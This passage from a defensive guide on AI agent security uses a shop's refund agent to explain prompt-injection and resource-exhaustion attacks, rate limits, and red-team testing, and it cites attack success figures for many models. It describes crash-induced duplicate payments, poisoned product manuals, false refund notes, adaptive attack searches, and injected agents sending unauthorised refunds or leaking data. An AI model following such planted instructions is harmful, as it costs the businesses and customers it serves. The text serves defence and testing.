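The point at which an agent stops can matter more than how much of its budget it has used. If the budget runs out after the agent issues a refund but before the host records it, a restarted agent may issue the refund again.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with crashes. Many agent programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state, and return to the latest one after a failure. In the attack, the person receiving a payment also controls one of the agent's tools. As soon as the payment goes through, that tool returns a response that crashes the agent. The program then returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays again.

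Banks normally prevent duplicate payments by rejecting a payment whose reference number they have already processed. That works for ordinary programs, which send exactly the same request when they retry. A language model writes the request again and may generate a new reference number, in which case the bank treats it as a new payment. When Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank, all ten trials with a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without one did. They used only one model, but they also found user reports of repeated tool calls and similar problems for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

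Frameworks differ in what they repeat when they resume an agent. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) compared 12 systems for saving and restoring agents. LangGraph reruns every step after the checkpoint, including tool calls, while CrewAI skips tasks that the checkpoint lists as completed. Skipping a task helps only if the framework recorded it as complete before the crash.

The shop's order database would block a second full refund, because the customer can't get back more than she paid, but it would not block a second £10 refund for a scratched £38 kettle. The host can prevent the duplicate by creating the reference number itself from the ticket and the action, so that every retry has the same number. Before retrying, it should also check with the payment system whether the first refund went through, as with an interrupted model call in the ledger.

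The host can avoid stopping partway through a refund by treating the refund, its record and the email to the customer as one unit. Before it allows the refund, it checks that the remaining budget covers all three. If not, it stops and passes the ticket to an employee before any money is paid, so there is nothing to undo.

Zheng and colleagues propose a more general remedy, in which a second model checks each call made after a restart against a log of earlier actions. They have not built it, and they note that an attacker might deceive the second model. For refunds, ordinary code can compare the order numbers and amounts.

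### A recovery pool that never refills

If a host ends every task at its first interruption, an attacker can easily stop honest work, but unlimited retries let him use up resources without limit. Chen and colleagues try to avoid both problems by reserving 10% of each task's total budget for recovery. All the steps of a task share this reserve, which is never refilled, and the host allows at most three recovery attempts per task. Because the reserve is part of the total budget, recovery never raises the maximum a task can use.

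Before each attempt, the host checks which actions have already succeeded. It doesn't repeat those, or any action whose outcome it can't establish. It then builds a new context from verified records, leaving out the results it had withheld. The new context probably explains much of the benefit, because the agent no longer has to process the text that used up its budget.

Chen and colleagues ran their framework with recovery switched on and off, using Qwen3.8-Flash. The figures are averages over four strengths of each attack:

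| Attack | Tasks completed without recovery | Tasks completed with recovery | Share of the pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized returns | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| Repeated padding | 21% | 58% | 39% |
| False timeouts | 31% | 55% | 32% |

Without an attack, the framework completed 76% of tasks. Under attack, limits without recovery would have left most customers waiting for an employee. Recovery regained more than half of the lost completions in each case. It worked least well against false timeouts, because the new context doesn't help if the tool keeps failing.

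Recovery was not always enough. Under the heaviest padding, completed tasks dropped from 57% to 43%. At the three lighter strengths, the agent did as well with the framework as without it, or slightly better. The drop may have occurred because the heaviest attack could add padding four times in a task, while the host allowed only three recovery attempts. With DeepSeek, the agent also completed fewer tasks with the framework than without it under the heaviest padding and the most frequent timeouts.

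A 10% recovery pool would be too small for the shop. It would hold 4,896 of the 48,960 tokens, enough for one model call but not for a second that includes a 1,000-token tool return. Three calls would need about 10,500 tokens, so the shop would have to set aside more than a fifth of the budget or raise the total.

### Tasks with no normal cost

These limits assume that honest tasks have a recognisable range of usage. Refund tickets do, but software fixes and research questions may not. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 programming problems, four times each. On the same problem, the most expensive run used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest on average, and 30 times as many in extreme cases. A limit high enough to allow those extreme runs would also let an attacker make a cheap run cost many times more before the host stopped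 it.

Nobody could reliably predict which problems would use a lot of tokens. Experts had estimated how long each problem would take a programmer, but 6.7% of those rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models' own predictions correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best) and were usually too low.

Strict limits are less harmful than this suggests, because success rates stopped rising at the higher costs and the expensive runs often involved viewing and editing the same files repeatedly. Cutting off the most expensive runs would lose some successes, but probably fewer than their share of the spending implies.

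The host can also update its forecast as the agent works. Ouyang and colleagues applied their forecasts to 288 recorded programming runs. Using the forecasts took 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget and let the same share of runs reach their recorded end. But a run can reach its end without solving the problem, and the recordings included no attacks.

Another option is to ask the model whether it can still finish the task. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *BAGEN* that stopping when the model judged a task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. However, in runs that went on to fail, the models still mostly predicted success after using 60% of the budget. An attacker could make this worse, because the model bases its judgement on context that includes the attacker's text.

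No limit catches an attacker who stays within the normal range. *OTora* explains that the usual safeguards react to invalid actions or refusals, so an attack that leaves the agent's actions and answer correct doesn't trigger them. If the poisoned manual raised each kettle ticket from 19,500 to 45,000 tokens, the host would stop none of them. At 40 such tickets a day, the shop would pay about $3 extra a day, or $1,100 a year. It could notice the attack by comparing the average cost of kettle tickets with that of other products, but a real fault in the kettle could also raise the average.

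A patient attacker could also raise the limit. If the shop recalibrates every month on all its recent tickets, the expensive kettle tickets will be included and push up the 95% quantile. The shop can slow this down by calibrating only on tickets that an employee has checked. It can also set a ceiling that doesn't depend on past use, based on what the shop would pay to have an employee handle the ticket instead.

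## What rate limits do against repeated injection attempts

The rate limits that keep costs down also restrict how often an attacker can try an injection. If the first version of his false refund note fails, he can reword it and open another ticket. His chance of success then depends on how many tickets the shop lets him open and how much each extra attempt adds to it.

### The attempts formula

Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

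1 − (1 − p)^k

Gray Swan measured this chance for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, using attacks that had already worked on several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. With p = 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is slightly too high, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

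The formula fails because p differs between scenarios. The benchmark's goals range from leaking confidential data to making unauthorised payments, and in some scenarios almost every attempt fails. Suppose that in 63 of 100 scenarios each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success, and that in the other 37 no attempt ever works. A single attempt then succeeds 4.7% of the time on average, ten attempts succeed in 34% of scenarios, and a hundred succeed in 63%. These figures almost exactly match Gray Swan's measurements. But the example has two adjustable numbers and only three results to match, so it doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios are immune, and an attack on some of them might succeed within a thousand attempts.

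A browser test that Anthropic published in September 2026 shows more directly that some scenarios are weaker than others. When Claude Fable 5.1 ran without safeguards against injection, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded. The attackers succeeded at least once in only 10 of the 110 scenarios, but would have done so in about 26 if all the scenarios had been equally weak.

With 200 attempts, the formula can be even further out. The table uses figures for Opus 4.5 from Anthropic and for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, all without safeguards:

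| Test | One attempt | Within 200 attempts, measured | Within 200 attempts, formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding, extended reasoning on | 0.3% | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use, extended reasoning off | 0.71% | 28.6% | 76% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, extended reasoning on | 17.8% | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |

Shade, the attacker in the Opus 4.5 tests, learns from its failures, which should make its later attempts better and push the results above the formula's prediction. The results were well below that prediction, so the differences between scenarios probably mattered more than the learning.

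The formula also exaggerates the benefit of a cap. It implies that allowing ten attempts instead of a hundred would cut the attacker's success rate from 99% to 38%. In Gray Swan's test, the same cap would have cut the rate by nearly half, from 63% to 33.6%.

### How often attacks work on recent models

Anthropic has stopped reporting the benchmark that Gray Swan used for Opus 4.5, because the latest Claude models resisted nearly all of its attacks. Gray Swan's newer benchmark covers only indirect injections, in which the attacker tries to steal or destroy data, take over a system or make a payment. The table gives results from the newer benchmark and from Anthropic's browser tests.

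| Model and date | Surface | Safeguards | Attempts per scenario | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Coding, tool use and computer use (28 scenarios) | None added | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, September 2026 | The same surfaces (37 scenarios) | General misuse classifiers, none for injection | 15 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | The same 37 scenarios | General misuse classifiers, none for injection | 15 | 1.0% |
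| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Coding, tool use and computer use (1,810 attacks) | OpenAI's safeguards on | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser (129 scenarios) | Auto mode | 10 | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Browser (110 scenarios) | Auto mode | 10 | None |

For the 15-attempt tests, the last column gives the estimated chance of at least one success, averaged over scenarios.

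Figures from different tests can't be compared. For Opus 5, the rate over 15 attempts was 2.0% in Anthropic's July figures and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. In the September test, Anthropic's misuse classifiers also sent some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

This handover can make attacks much more likely to succeed. In the coding test, 0.56% of Shade's attempts had succeeded against Opus 5. When Anthropic repeated the test, 2.68% succeeded, probably because a classifier for cyberattacks had passed 57% of the answered requests to Opus 4.8. A company that buys access to a model should therefore find out which model answers when a filter redirects a request.

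The result for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% on the same benchmark. In OpenAI's own test of indirect injection, which counts single attempts, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks and Sol 96.23%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe attempts in test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

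Attack success also varies with how the agent is used. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The tool-use figure is the most relevant to the shop's agent, which calls tools and never operates a screen, but the test was limited, so the true rate could still be slightly above zero.

At such low rates, the formula works well. Attackers succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs against Fable 5.1, or 0.07%. For 15 attempts, the formula predicts a success rate of 1.05%, and Gray Swan reports 1.0%. But five successes are too few to tell whether some scenarios are much weaker than the rest.

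The attackers in the September browser test had developed their texts against Opus 4.7, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who adapts his text to auto mode. Fable 5.1 is also no longer the newest version, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### When a cap on attempts works

A rate limit works best against an attacker who has to use the shop's own agent, needs its replies to improve his injected text, and can't hide who he is. The customer with the false refund note meets all three conditions because he can reach the agent only by opening tickets, learns from its reply whether the note worked, and has to log in.

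Many strong attacks are automated searches, like the one Nasr and colleagues used, and they depend on seeing how the agent reacts. Another such search, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5 in an email test by Google DeepMind, according to SecurityWeek. Both models are now old. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a search in which the target returns a probability score for each suggested text. A customer attacking the shop's agent learns much less from each attempt, only whether he got the refund and what the email said, so he needs more attempts.

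The shop's bucket of five tickets, refilled at five a day, would stretch a search of 200 attempts over 39 days. Without a limit, a program could run the same search in an afternoon. But because the bucket keeps refilling, a patient attacker can make a hundredth attempt after 19 days. The delay protects the shop only if someone uses the time to find the attacker.

Suppose the shop notices a share d of failed attempts and closes the account the first time it notices one. The attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is:

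p / (p + d(1 − p))

If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success and the shop notices 30% of failures, the attacker has a 21% chance of succeeding before he is noticed, however patient he is. If the shop notices only 10% of failures, his chance rises to 45%. With unlimited attempts and nobody watching, he would almost certainly succeed eventually.

The formula assumes that the shop reacts to an alarm at once. If an employee reviews alarms once a day, the rate limit determines whether five attempts or five thousand can arrive before she looks. She should review the alarm before the shop closes an account, because a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would otherwise lock out honest customers.

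Rate limits work only if the host counts attempts correctly. A customer can put a new version of his note into every reply on the same ticket, so one ticket with twenty replies may contain twenty attempts. The shop should limit how many texts from one customer reach the model in a day, including replies, attachments and delivery notes. The size cap on each text keeps him from packing dozens of versions into one message.

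Caps become more useful as models get better at resisting injection. If p is 0.1%, an attacker needs an average of 1,000 attempts, which would take 199 days under the shop's rate limit. If p is 20%, he needs an average of five, and the bucket lets him make all five on the first morning.

### Attempts that the limit doesn't count

An attacker with many accounts can avoid most of the delay. If the 200 accounts described earlier opened 1,000 tickets at once, the formula gives a 63% chance that at least one would work at p = 0.1%. A cap on the total number of tickets would slow the attack, but it would also affect honest customers.

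An attacker can also practise on an imitation of the whole agent, as he might on a copy of the detector. He rents access to the same model and tests his text there until it works reliably, so the shop receives only the finished version and has no record of the hundreds of failures. The model's provider could notice these tests, but not if the attacker downloads a model and runs it himself.

A stronger version of Shade gives an idea of what practice can achieve. Gray Swan trained it for longer, on a wider range of attacks and on the same 40 coding scenarios that it later used for the test. The table shows the share of single attempts that succeeded:

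| Model, with extended reasoning | Without injection probes | With injection probes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% |

A cap would hardly matter against an attack that works nine times in ten. Even if each attempt has only an 18.21% chance of success, the formula gives a 63% chance that at least one of five will succeed, and a customer can open five tickets at once. All the successful attacks in the Fable 5.1 test came from requests that Opus 4.8 answered in its place, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

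Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test. A real attacker would have to guess the shop's instructions, tools and rules, and a text that works on his imitation may fail on the real agent. But texts that work on one agent often work on another. The browser attacks developed against Opus 4.7 were also tried on newer models with the safeguards off, and succeeded in 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 6.04% on Fable 5. The shop can also make practising on an imitation less useful by keeping its instructions private, though it should assume some will leak.

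### One planted page and many readers

With the poisoned kettle manual, the attacker doesn't have to repeat anything, because each reading by an agent counts as another attempt.

If a text succeeds in 0.1% of readings, the expected number of hijacked sessions is the number of readings times 0.001:

| Readings of the planted text | Expected hijacked sessions | Chance of at least one, by the formula |
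|---|---|---|
| 40 (one day's kettle tickets) | 0.04 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 14,600 (one year's kettle tickets) | 14.6 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Almost 100% |

A million readings therefore lead to 1,000 hijacked sessions, even though no reader exceeds a limit. In the shop, a stricter limit on tickets per customer would only make it harder for people with broken kettles to get help.

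The expected number of hijacks doesn't depend on the readings being independent, but the way the hijacks are distributed does. The 1,000 sessions could be scattered over thousands of companies, or nearly all could belong to one company whose agent is weak against that particular text, so a company can't conclude from an average of 0.1% that its own rate is 0.1%.

The 0.1% figure is Fable 5.1's rounded rate for a single attempt, measured with attacks Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. Most text that people plant on the web is probably much weaker, but many companies use models that are easier to hijack. Checks on tool calls also stop some hijacked sessions from doing damage, and repeated attempts do not make these checks less effective.

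### Counting by source as well as by user

To notice a planted text, the host has to count what happens after the agent reads each source, across all customers' tickets. The host already labels each text with its source when adding it to the context. It can also store a fingerprint of the exact wording (a short code that changes if anyone edits the text) and record who was able to write it.

Capping how often the agent reads a source would be a mistake, because the manual for a popular kettle should be read often. Counting detector alarms doesn't help much either. A detector normally gives the same text the same score, so forty alarms about one manual are no stronger evidence than one. The host can scan each version once and store the result. The shop can also afford to have an employee read a document that reaches 40 tickets a day.

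The agent's behaviour is more informative, because the same text may sway the model in one session and fail in the next. The host can count blocked tool calls and refused approvals across all tickets that used a given source. Suppose 1% of ordinary tickets include a blocked call. Of forty kettle tickets a day, an average of 0.4 would then include one, and four or more would do so by chance on fewer than one day in a thousand. If the count reaches four in a day, the host can withhold the manual from the agent until someone has checked it.

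This won't catch every planted text. An injection that the model ignores produces no blocked call, and a successful one may use only calls that the rules permit. At 0.1%, the shop would see one hijacked kettle ticket about every 25 days, too rarely to form a cluster. A model provider or a large mail service would be in a better position, since it may handle the same text for thousands of companies and could warn them all.

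The shop can also limit the damage without detecting the attack. For example, it could cap total automatic refunds at £200 a day across all tickets where an agent has read the kettle's manual, and send any further refunds to an employee. Because the cap applies to the manual as a source, it holds even if every ticket comes from a different honest customer. To enforce it, the host has to keep the source label when an agent summarises the manual or saves part of it to memory.

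Attackers can respond by spreading their text over more sources:

- **More places.** The attacker puts the paragraph into a hundred manuals or websites, so that each one stays below the threshold.
- **More versions.** He has a model reword every copy, which gives each a new fingerprint. A website he controls can even show different wording to each visitor.
- **Shared sites.** He posts the text as a review on a large retailer's site. If the host counts by website, thousands of honest reviews hide his, and blocking the site would lose them all.

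For shared sites, the host should count attempts by the author's account where it can, although an attacker can open more accounts. The host can also count attempts by destination, since a hundred reworded paragraphs may all try to send money to the same bank account or customers to the same telephone number. A count by destination is harder to avoid than a count by text because opening a new bank account takes more effort than rewording a paragraph.

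Counting attempts by source also lets attackers get a legitimate source blocked. A rival manufacturer could post an obvious injection in a review of the kettle, hoping that shops will stop their agents from reading anything about it. The shop should therefore have an employee review each blocked source. In the meantime, the agent can still handle kettle tickets using the shop's own order records and refund policy.

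## Testing whether the defences work

The shop can test its checks and limits by attacking its own agent. The test requires a copy of the system with fake payment and mail services that record every request.

### Four results from the same runs

A basic test has six steps:

1. **Build the copy.** It uses the same model, tools, host code and limits as the real system.
2. **Choose honest tickets.** The shop takes them from its records and includes awkward ones, such as a customer returning six items.
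3. **Define success.** For each ticket, a short program checks the fake payment system and outbox after the run. The agent's own report doesn't count, because an injection can change it.
4. **Run the tickets without an attack.**
5. **Run them again with planted text.** The testers use every path that an outsider can write to. Some texts ask for a false refund or private data, and others ask for extra work.
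6. **Repeat the runs.** A model can respond differently to the same input, so one run per ticket is not enough.

The testers then report four results together: tasks completed without an attack, tasks completed under attack, attacker goals reached, and resources used. The table uses invented figures for 100 tickets to show why one result is not enough.

| Set-up | Completed, no attack | Completed, under attack | False refunds or leaks | Average tokens under attack |
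|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 92 | 70 | 30 | 240,000 |
| Host refuses every ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector ends the task at any alarm | 90 | 12 | 3 | 8,000 |
| Checks on tool calls, no budget | 88 | 81 | 1 | 240,000 |
| Checks on tool calls, budget too small | 41 | 35 | 1 | 14,000 |

An agent that refuses every ticket gets a perfect security score but helps no customers. The detector does well in the first and third columns, but anyone who plants an injection in the kettle's manual can stop the agent from helping with kettles. The checks on tool calls stop nearly all the false refunds but don't reduce the bill.

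All four results have to come from the same settings. Otherwise a supplier could measure completed tasks with a lenient detector threshold and blocked attacks with a strict one. The results also have to come from the model the shop uses. The *INFUSE* benchmark (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attacked runs and found that stricter instructions were the most effective single defence it tried, but their effect on ordinary work varied between models.

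### How AgentDojo builds a test

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of the results in earlier sections, pairs user tasks, such as paying a bill, with injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals, such as sending the attacker money. Its banking tests pair 16 user tasks with nine injection tasks, which gives 144 combinations. After each run, a program checks the simulated bank, mailbox or calendar to see whether the attack succeeded.

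In a similar test for the shop, the user task would be to handle the ticket about order 4417, and the injection task would be to refund £380. The program would look for payments of £38 and £380. Two teams can compare their results because nobody has to judge whether the agent seemed hijacked.

The weak point of a fixed set of test attacks is the planted text. AgentDojo's standard attack, for example, inserts the attacker's goal into a template, and developers can train models and detectors on published templates. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) argue that as models improve, results from a fixed set increasingly reflect how outdated the templates are.

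Fixed test sets also leave out whole kinds of attack. Damianakis and Psounis use a catalogue that sorts injections into six classes by how the text is built, and the usual agent benchmarks cover only two to four of them. Chang and colleagues sorted the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine properties, such as whether the text is hidden and whether it tries to change the agent's memory. Combined, the nine benchmarks had no test for 13% of the possible pairs of categories. When Chang and colleagues generated new variants of 40 AgentDojo office cases, they found successful attacks that the original cases had not revealed.

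Tests can easily miss an injected instruction that takes effect only under certain conditions. For example, a paragraph planted in the manual might apply only when a refund exceeds £100. If all the test tickets concern £38 kettles, the testers will record a failed attack.

### What an adaptive test adds

In an adaptive test, like those by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker sees the result of each attempt and tries again. Damianakis and Psounis's program AutoPI does this with two models. The first receives the user's task and the attacker's goal, then writes one injection for each of 132 ways of constructing them. The second reads the record of each failed attempt and explains what went wrong, and the first rewrites the injection. On AgentDojo, AutoPI got more than 90% of the catalogue's 34 broader techniques to work at least once against Qwen3.6-35B. No other attack method in the comparison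 exceeded 65%.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a ready-made attack succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, while an adaptive one succeeded in 6 of 80 within 25 attempts. The most robust model in the main test, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 attempts and 66% with the full allowance. Success rates are therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

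An adaptive search can still overlook a weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. An attacker restricted to one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation, reduced this to 36%. The general attacker could try more techniques but did not fully explore the one that worked best.

These tests favour the attacker, so their results don't measure how often a real attack would succeed. A fixed set of tests takes little effort to run and is repeatable, so the shop could run it after every small change and save adaptive tests for launches and for its most dangerous tools.

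### Changing one factor at a time

Testers who change the model, the detector and the attack's wording together can't tell which change affected the result. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method, from a study of 14 models, for adapting the attacks while isolating one variable at a time.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) gives a detailed example of such a design. Its four experiments used the same 20 scenarios and agent program, but varied which tool output in the chain contained the injection, how the injection was framed, how many turns the agent could take and which of two model families it used. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's chosen string appeared in the arguments of a call to an action tool, such as one that sends email or deletes a file.

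This measure is quick and objective, but it counts a call as soon as the model proposes it. The shop should record how many calls the model proposed and how many the host allowed, since its argument checks affect only the second count.

Twenty scenarios are also too few for fine comparisons. If an attack worked in 12 of 20 cases (60%) in one position and 5 of 20 (25%) in another, a standard exact test for two independent groups would give a p-value of 0.054, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 5% of the time.

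The shop could test its own defences by comparing four versions of the agent: one with no defences, one with only the detector, one with only the checks on tool calls, and one with both. The two defences may stop many of the same attacks. If so, adding the second would give little extra protection and cause more false stops. The results may differ with another model, so the shop would have to repeat the comparison after upgrading the model.

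### Thousands of attacks with the same trick

Companies also use successful test attacks to train their models. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), a Help Net Security news article from November 2026, reports an experiment in which the larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence. Researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH ran two automated attack tools against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks and tested both versions with three attacks that were not used in the training.

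| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks hijacked after retraining, by the most successful new attack | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The researchers attributed at least part of the gap to repetition. Once a tool found a trick that worked, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished, it reused the trick on task after task. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but these measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy its check by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

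The test was small, and the researchers had chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the gap of eight tasks could be partly due to chance. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried. Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result, in which training on attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

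High success and variety do not always conflict. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that its more successful trained attackers also tended to produce more varied attacks, although reinforcement learning did not automatically increase variety.

PIPETTE, the Waterloo group's remedy, sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Agents hardened in the usual way can instead learn to quit whenever data looks suspicious, as the detector in the invented table does. When not under attack, the retrained Qwen3-4B completed 63 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks (64.95%), up from 60 (61.86%) before retraining. Attackers with about 250 attempts still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

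A shop told that a product has survived thousands of attacks should ask how many techniques they used, because attacks that look unrelated can share one. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* grouped 1,433 winning attacks from a competition and found that a fake approval from a vice-president, used on an expenses agent, relied on the same technique as an attack that multiplied a factory's reorder by 50. The shop can group its own findings by technique, leave one technique out while it tunes the defences, and then test with that technique.

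### Recordings and live runs

Testers can try out a new limit with little effort by using a recorded session. The host reads the session's token counts and tool calls, and the testers see where the limit would have stopped it. This works well for checking that a stricter budget would not have cut off last month's legitimate tickets.

But the events recorded after a call don't show what would have happened if the host had refused it. The agent might have tried another tool, and the attacker might have sent smaller returns.

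Deleting old tool returns from a recording would only lower the token count, but when Zhang and colleagues ran the agents again without those returns, most of the tasks that depended on them failed. Their set of recorded attacks was also limited because 28 of the 80 saved logs contained only a summary of the session and could not be replayed.

Some tests combine the two methods. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan collected 85 recorded agent sessions, replayed each up to the point where the agent would read the injection, and let the new model continue from there. The report warns that continuing from another model's steps can cause unexpected behaviour. The attacker's goal also had to be achievable in one turn, which excludes attacks such as making an agent repeat searches for an hour.

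For prompt bombing, then, the shop needs some live runs in which a fake tool server adjusts its returns to what the agent does.

### What no successful attacks can prove

Suppose a test has n independent trials and each attack succeeds with probability r. The chance of seeing no success is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

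r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 129 trials, this is 2.3%. The rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials gives the same answer.

| Trials, all without a success | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 720 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With 14,600 kettle tickets a year, a rate of 2.3% would mean about 336 hijacked sessions.

The trials have to be independent. In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 with auto mode, attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios and none succeeded. Attempts at the same scenario have much in common, so it is safer to count 129 scenarios than 1,290 trials. On that count, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios might be breakable within ten attempts. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would put the success rate per attempt below 0.23%.

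A study can also have many runs in total but few in each comparison. *DefenseComposer* (2026) is based on 26,222 runs, but many of its comparisons have only 40. With 40 runs, one different outcome changes the result by 2.5 percentage points. For no successes in 40 runs, the paper gives an upper limit of 8.8% on the success rate, using a slightly more cautious formula.

Statistics from a test can't account for attacks that the test left out. In auto mode's test, none of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they covered 72 scenarios. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a researcher then used a different kind of targeted attack and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

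### Looking for limits in the code

Buyers and auditors often can't run such tests and have to judge a product from its code. Zhang and colleagues' audit of MCP projects shows how to do this and how easily a quick search can mislead.

The researchers began with 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and related software. A program searched the files for wording typical of resource limits, and two of the researchers independently read every match. The stricter of two searches flagged 71 repositories. Of the 68 that the researchers could decide on, 51 had a working safeguard and the other quarter were false matches. The looser search found 20 more repositories with a working safeguard, for a total of 71, or 1.9% of the 3,830.

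The collected files were only a small part of the code, a median of one file per repository. The researchers therefore picked 100 repositories at random and examined all the code in the 95 that were still public, a median of 26 files each. They found a verified safeguard in 17 of the 95 (17.9%, 95% confidence interval 11.5% to 26.8%). The search of the collected files had missed 16 of those 17.

None combined all four controls, on input size, context growth, tool calls and spending. A reviewer can look for each kind of control in turn, but also has to confirm that it is enforced. For example, a setting called "max_calls" does nothing unless some code compares the number of calls with it and refuses the next call once the limit is reached. The reviewer has to find that code and check that no other route to the tool bypasses it.

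Code alone can't show whether a deployed system has effective limits. An operator may set limits outside the repository, in the deployment settings, a gateway in front of the server or the model provider's account. An operator can also switch off a limit that the code contains, or set it far too high. Since the host is the best place for most of these limits, a tool server without them may still be part of a well-protected system.

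The reviewer should therefore ask to see the limits on the running system and then have someone exceed them in a test account. If the limit is ten model calls, the log should show that the host refused the eleventh.

### Checks to repeat in operation

Even a thorough test describes the agent on one day. The shop needs alarms for what happens afterwards, and the most useful ones follow cost and call patterns:

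- the average cost of a ticket for each product, compared with the previous month
- the share of tickets that reach a limit
- tool calls in an unusual order, such as an email to an outside address straight after a document search
- repeated calls to one tool with nearly the same arguments

The shop should test the alarms too. Once a month, an employee could open a ticket that makes the agent do harmless extra work, and measure how long someone takes to respond. If the agent can pay out £1,000 an hour without approval, a two-hour response time may cost £2,000.

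Every path needs a new test when the model changes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. They depended more on the model's family and training than on its general ability, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. Attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on many others, with transfer rates of 44% to 81%. The shop should keep such attacks in its standard set.

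An upgrade can also make an agent more resistant to injections from one source and less resistant to those from another. Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's finding that training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted. A tester who checked only tool results would have seen the improvement but missed the new weakness.

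At least the fixed set of tests should be run whenever a tool is added, a tool description changes or a detector is updated. The set also has to grow, as NIST concluded from its experiments on hijacked agents. Every attack that gets through in operation should become a test case, along with a few variants that use the same technique in different words.

Finally, the shop should practise shutting the agent down. The person on duty needs the authority to do it without waiting for a manager, and a way to stop one tool, such as refunds, while the agent goes on answering questions. In a full shutdown, the host blocks new tool calls, and staff cancel the agent's access keys at the payment and mail services in case a copy of the program is still running. Staff also check the outcome of any refund in progress, send waiting tickets to employees and save the logs.

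A drill on the real system, at a quiet hour, shows how long this takes and what staff overlooked, such as a second server with its own key. The drill should include the restart, because staff have to remove the planted text from the manual and from any notes the agent saved before they switch the agent back on. Otherwise, the first kettle ticket will start the attack again.
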